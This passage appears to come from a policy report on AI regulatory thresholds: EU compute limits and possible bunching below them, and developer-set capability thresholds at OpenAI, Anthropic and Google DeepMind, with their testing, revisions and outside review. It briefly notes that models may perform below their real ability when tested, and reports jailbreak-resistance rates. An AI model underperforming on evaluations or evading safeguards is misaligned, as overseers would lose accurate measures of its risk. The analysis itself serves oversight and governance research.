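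European regulators should know more, because providers have to notify them of models above the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Web and news searches in December 2026 found no official list. One legal website mentions a list from May 2026 but gives no source.

The European Commission evidently has some of this information. It says its AI Office has been receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them since 2025. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, so the office must know roughly who they are.

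Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not say which companies had been asked to detail their safety practices, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly ones not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Only providers of models with systemic risk must file one, so OpenAI presumably accepts that it has such a model, but the report doesn't include how much compute any model took.

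Other public documents also contain little information. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin checked the training data summaries that the Act requires and could find only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. These summaries don't have to state training compute, but the missing ones suggest that researchers can't count on developers to volunteer it.

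### Why a real cluster could stay hidden

Few models are near either line. Epoch AI's table has 19 between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nine or ten for each doubling. At that density, the range from 10²⁵ to 22 per cent above it would hold 2.7 models on average. If every developer in that range shrank its model, the range would be empty, but it would also be empty by chance about one time in 15. Errors of a factor of two in the compute estimates would hide a gap that narrow. By contrast, Ito and Sallee found an excess of about 285 car models at a single regulatory step in Japan.

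A large response would be easier to detect. If developers had cheap substitutes for compute, they might shrink models planned at up to 2.4 times the threshold, as in the earlier European example. The range above 10²⁵ would then contain about 12 fewer models. The table shows no such shortage, but it covers a period when developers had little reason to stay below the threshold.

The duties are recent, and the American state laws are newer than the European one. Even in Europe, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Some models released in 2026 must have been in planning before the rules were settled.

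Public data are least complete for the models that developers are most likely to keep below a compute limit. A company can't stay below 10²⁵ operations and compete with training runs 50 times as large, so any avoidance of that limit probably involves smaller developers or secondary products. Epoch AI's projections include only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ operations, but only 156 of them counted as notable. A shortage of models near 10²⁵ in later data could therefore mean that developers avoided the range or that nobody recorded the models in it.

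Epoch AI also counts V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This method avoids counting every small variant, and it fits the European rule when one company does all the work. But it would not reveal whether a company had divided its work to keep each part under a compute limit.

### Data that would settle the question

A proper test needs the actual compute of every model from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including little-known ones. Notifications alone won't provide this, since developers don't have to report models below the threshold. The AI Act requires the technical documentation for an ordinary general-purpose model to state the compute used, and the AI Office can ask for it. Open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this requirement, but their developers often publish the figures.

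The office would then have to check the totals. Cloud bills and logs of chip use could expose false ones, as payroll records exposed false headcounts in France. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer to a request, so companies have more reason to be accurate in those answers than in a press release.

The Commission could use planning documents to compare a developer's compute estimate from before the main training run with the final total. If many runs planned at 1.1 × 10²⁵ ended at 9.5 × 10²⁴, while runs planned at 3 × 10²⁵ used about as much compute as planned, the threshold would be the likely cause of the reductions. This comparison would miss a company that planned its run to stay under the threshold from the start, so researchers would also need plans from before the Act.

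A change in the Commission's threshold would provide the strongest test. If the Commission raised it to 3 × 10²⁵ and models began to cluster just below the new threshold, as Japanese cars followed the weight steps, budgets and chip supply could not easily explain the shift.

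## Capability thresholds that developers set and test themselves

Leading AI developers also set thresholds that describe a dangerous ability instead of an amount of compute, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. The developer defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has reached it. Anthropic and OpenAI have several times declared that a model had reached a threshold, or treated it as though it had because they weren't sure. They have also rewritten thresholds and safeguards, sometimes only days before applying them.

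At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds of this kind. Some current thresholds hardly meet a condition in that agreement, quoted by Raman and colleagues: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

### From an ability to a safeguard

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same basic steps. The company describes an ability that could lead to severe harm, and its staff run tests that should give warning before a model acquires it. If senior managers decide from the results that the model has or may have the ability, the company adds safeguards.

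OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can build working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems", using flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches it if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

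Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the lower of these covers a model that could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. Anthropic responds with a package called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes security measures against theft of the model and programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The other two thresholds concern AI systems in trusted positions that could carry out sabotage, and AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up.

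Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to give staff time to prepare. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for one of the hacking levels. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level itself, but that a later version might within months.

### Where judgement comes in

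Testers can't measure "many hardened systems" or "significantly help" the way an importer can measure a lamp's power in watts, so they have to choose tasks that stand in for the ability.

OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Its training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI wrote a second test using 20 more recently published ones. OpenAI also had experts direct the model to attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and Astra broke into both.

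A security firm's tests gave a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly the stronger model, but it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and its predecessor did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Either there were too few challenges to separate the levels, or models find different tasks hard than people do. Either way, a threshold set at "hard" would be less precise than it sounds.

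Results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 per cent of attempts. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An attacker can try as often as he likes, but a tester has to choose a number of attempts. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the model would be far below it with one attempt and above it with ten.

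Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that a model may also perform below its real ability when tested.

In the notch model, a developer that tests weakly can stay under a line while giving up very little, because it keeps the AI model it wanted. Anthropic disclosed its own shortfall, which a company trying to stay under the line would have had little reason to do.

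Testers also need a margin for error. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), so that the warning would come while a model was still that far below the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, the buffer lasts about ten months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold a year, it lasts about five.

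Anthropic dropped the figure of six in October 2024 because it could not predict abilities well enough to say how large its buffer was. Raman and colleagues instead recommend responding to uncertainty by setting thresholds with a generous margin of safety. Anthropic had good reason to distrust the figure, but that did not justify having no minimum buffer at all.

The company makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

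### When a company can't rule an ability out

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was well short of a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give a novice serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution when it rated its ChatGPT agent High in biology without firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

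These decisions are evidence against the suspicion that a company testing its own models will always rate them below the threshold. They also did fairly little commercial harm, because the extra filters covered a narrow range of subjects that few customers ask about, and a high rating helps advertise a model as powerful.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It confirmed the rating, its first at the Critical level, on 1 September and released the model two days later.

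OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as automatic screening and monitoring, would have had to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI concluded that these layers together reduced the risk sufficiently, but the framework sets no failure rate above which OpenAI would have had to decide otherwise.

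Outside evidence for the rating came in December. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

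The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore supports the rating of what the models can do, but not OpenAI's judgement that the released versions are safe. For GPT-6 Astra, the result also came three months after release. An outside evaluator matters most when the company rates a model below a threshold and the evaluator isn't sure, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

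### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, double both the pace it would have without significant help from AI and the best sustained pace achieved without that help. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

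Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A company at the threshold would therefore make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) each year.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it ruled out counting a doubling relative to what would have happened without AI. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools but stays steady with them, the threshold isn't met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, while the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

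Anthropic's next risk report covered its models up to 15 July, a week after the July revision took effect. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the ninefold example, that is a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with the 81-fold gain needed.

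METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

A chip at 98.5 per cent of an export limit would suggest deliberate design, but a growth estimate is much too uncertain to support that inference. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later estimated Anthropic's progress to be about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the ninefold example, that range runs from 17-fold to 729-fold gains a year. The outcome in August therefore depended on how the policy treated uncertainty. If Anthropic had still needed to rule the ability out, METR's finding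 would probably have been enough to trigger the safeguards. Under the current wording, Anthropic has to determine that the threshold is met.

Anthropic did so on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner sees a good reason to allow this, since the research behind a trend has already happened by the time the trend shows up in test scores. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen.

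### Thresholds rewritten near a decision

| Date | Change | What came next | Company's stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later | At the level first chosen, the ability didn't call for ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | o3 model a day later | Usage rules and investigations of misuse will deal with it |
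| May 2025 | Anthropic: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4 eight days later | Theft by staff adds little to the risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: a commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards gives way to company plans and advice to the industry | First report under the new policy | One company can't make the industry safe by stopping alone |
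| July 2026 | Anthropic: AI that only keeps progress from slowing doesn't meet the research threshold | Coverage date of the August risk report a week later | Such a trend may not accelerate |

The timing alone proves little. A company that releases a model every two months would, by chance, make about 13 per cent of its revisions in the eight days before a release, and the table includes some revisions that attracted attention because of their timing. Companies also have an innocent reason to revise a policy just before they need it, because that is when they find out what is wrong with it, but that is also when they find out which promises they can't keep.

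The May 2025 change looks worst in this respect. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, complained at the time that Anthropic had lowered its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for getting around the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. That ranking is reasonable, but an employee who stole the model and posted it online would also give many people access to an unguarded model.

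*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) notes that OpenAI removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the risks it treats as critical. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. A slow change in what millions of people believe would have trouble meeting these criteria, however serious it was. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

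An older complaint, made in the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is that the 2025 version was not much of a commitment because it left open how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The critique also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was working out much of that response while Astra was already in development.

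Companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. Anthropic's policy has none for hacking, the ability on which OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz accepts that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify but still finds the omission odd.

The biggest change was Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least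 careful will set the pace.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about these limits is better than keeping commitments Anthropic won't follow. It thinks that whether the change does good overall depends on what Anthropic does next and how other companies react.

In the notch model, the rewrite made F smaller. Crossing the research threshold now commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its own AI development and more reporting. Anthropic has to delay development only in special cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A company with less to lose from crossing a line has less reason to deny that it has crossed, which may help explain why Anthropic could announce the crossing nine days before its shares began trading. But because the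 rewrite also weakened what crossing requires, the announcement protects the public less than it would have under the old policy.

### An ability compared with a compute count

A capability threshold is more closely tied to harm than a compute threshold is. A skilled hacking model built through distillation with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below both the European and American compute limits, but it could still meet OpenAI's Critical definition. Better algorithms also don't make that definition obsolete.

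Capability is much harder to measure, though. Tests can only be run once a model exists, and they become less useful as models improve. The AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest test network, and Astra solved it on the institute's first try. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve. Once a model gets full marks, a test can't show how far past the threshold it is.

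An auditor may be able to detect a false compute total by checking it against cloud bills and chip logs. But if a developer uses a weak capability test, the records will accurately show a low score, and the auditor would have to run a better test to find out what the first one missed.

### What outside reviewers can check

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, an outside reviewer, had access to some private material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The conclusion could still have been right, but this would have been harder to judge from the public report alone.

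Reviewers work on terms that the company has agreed to. METR (2026), a September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing.

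In November METR had much wider access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still give the main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been cut. That is more useful than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic.

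Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a model crosses the research threshold and the public report covering it leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. It is unclear whether the November decision made a review compulsory, because it concerned Anthropic's overall pace and future models, and Anthropic did not consider its newest model to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to go further by placing independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

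Anthropic posts marked-up copies of most revisions to its safety framework, so anyone can see which words changed and when. GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks. State laws now require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, so a company that breaks a promise may be fined. This makes existing promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in the next version.

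About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside firm to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The firm does not judge whether the thresholds are set correctly or whether the resulting decisions were sound, so a company could pass every audit with a threshold so high that models would become dangerous before reaching it.
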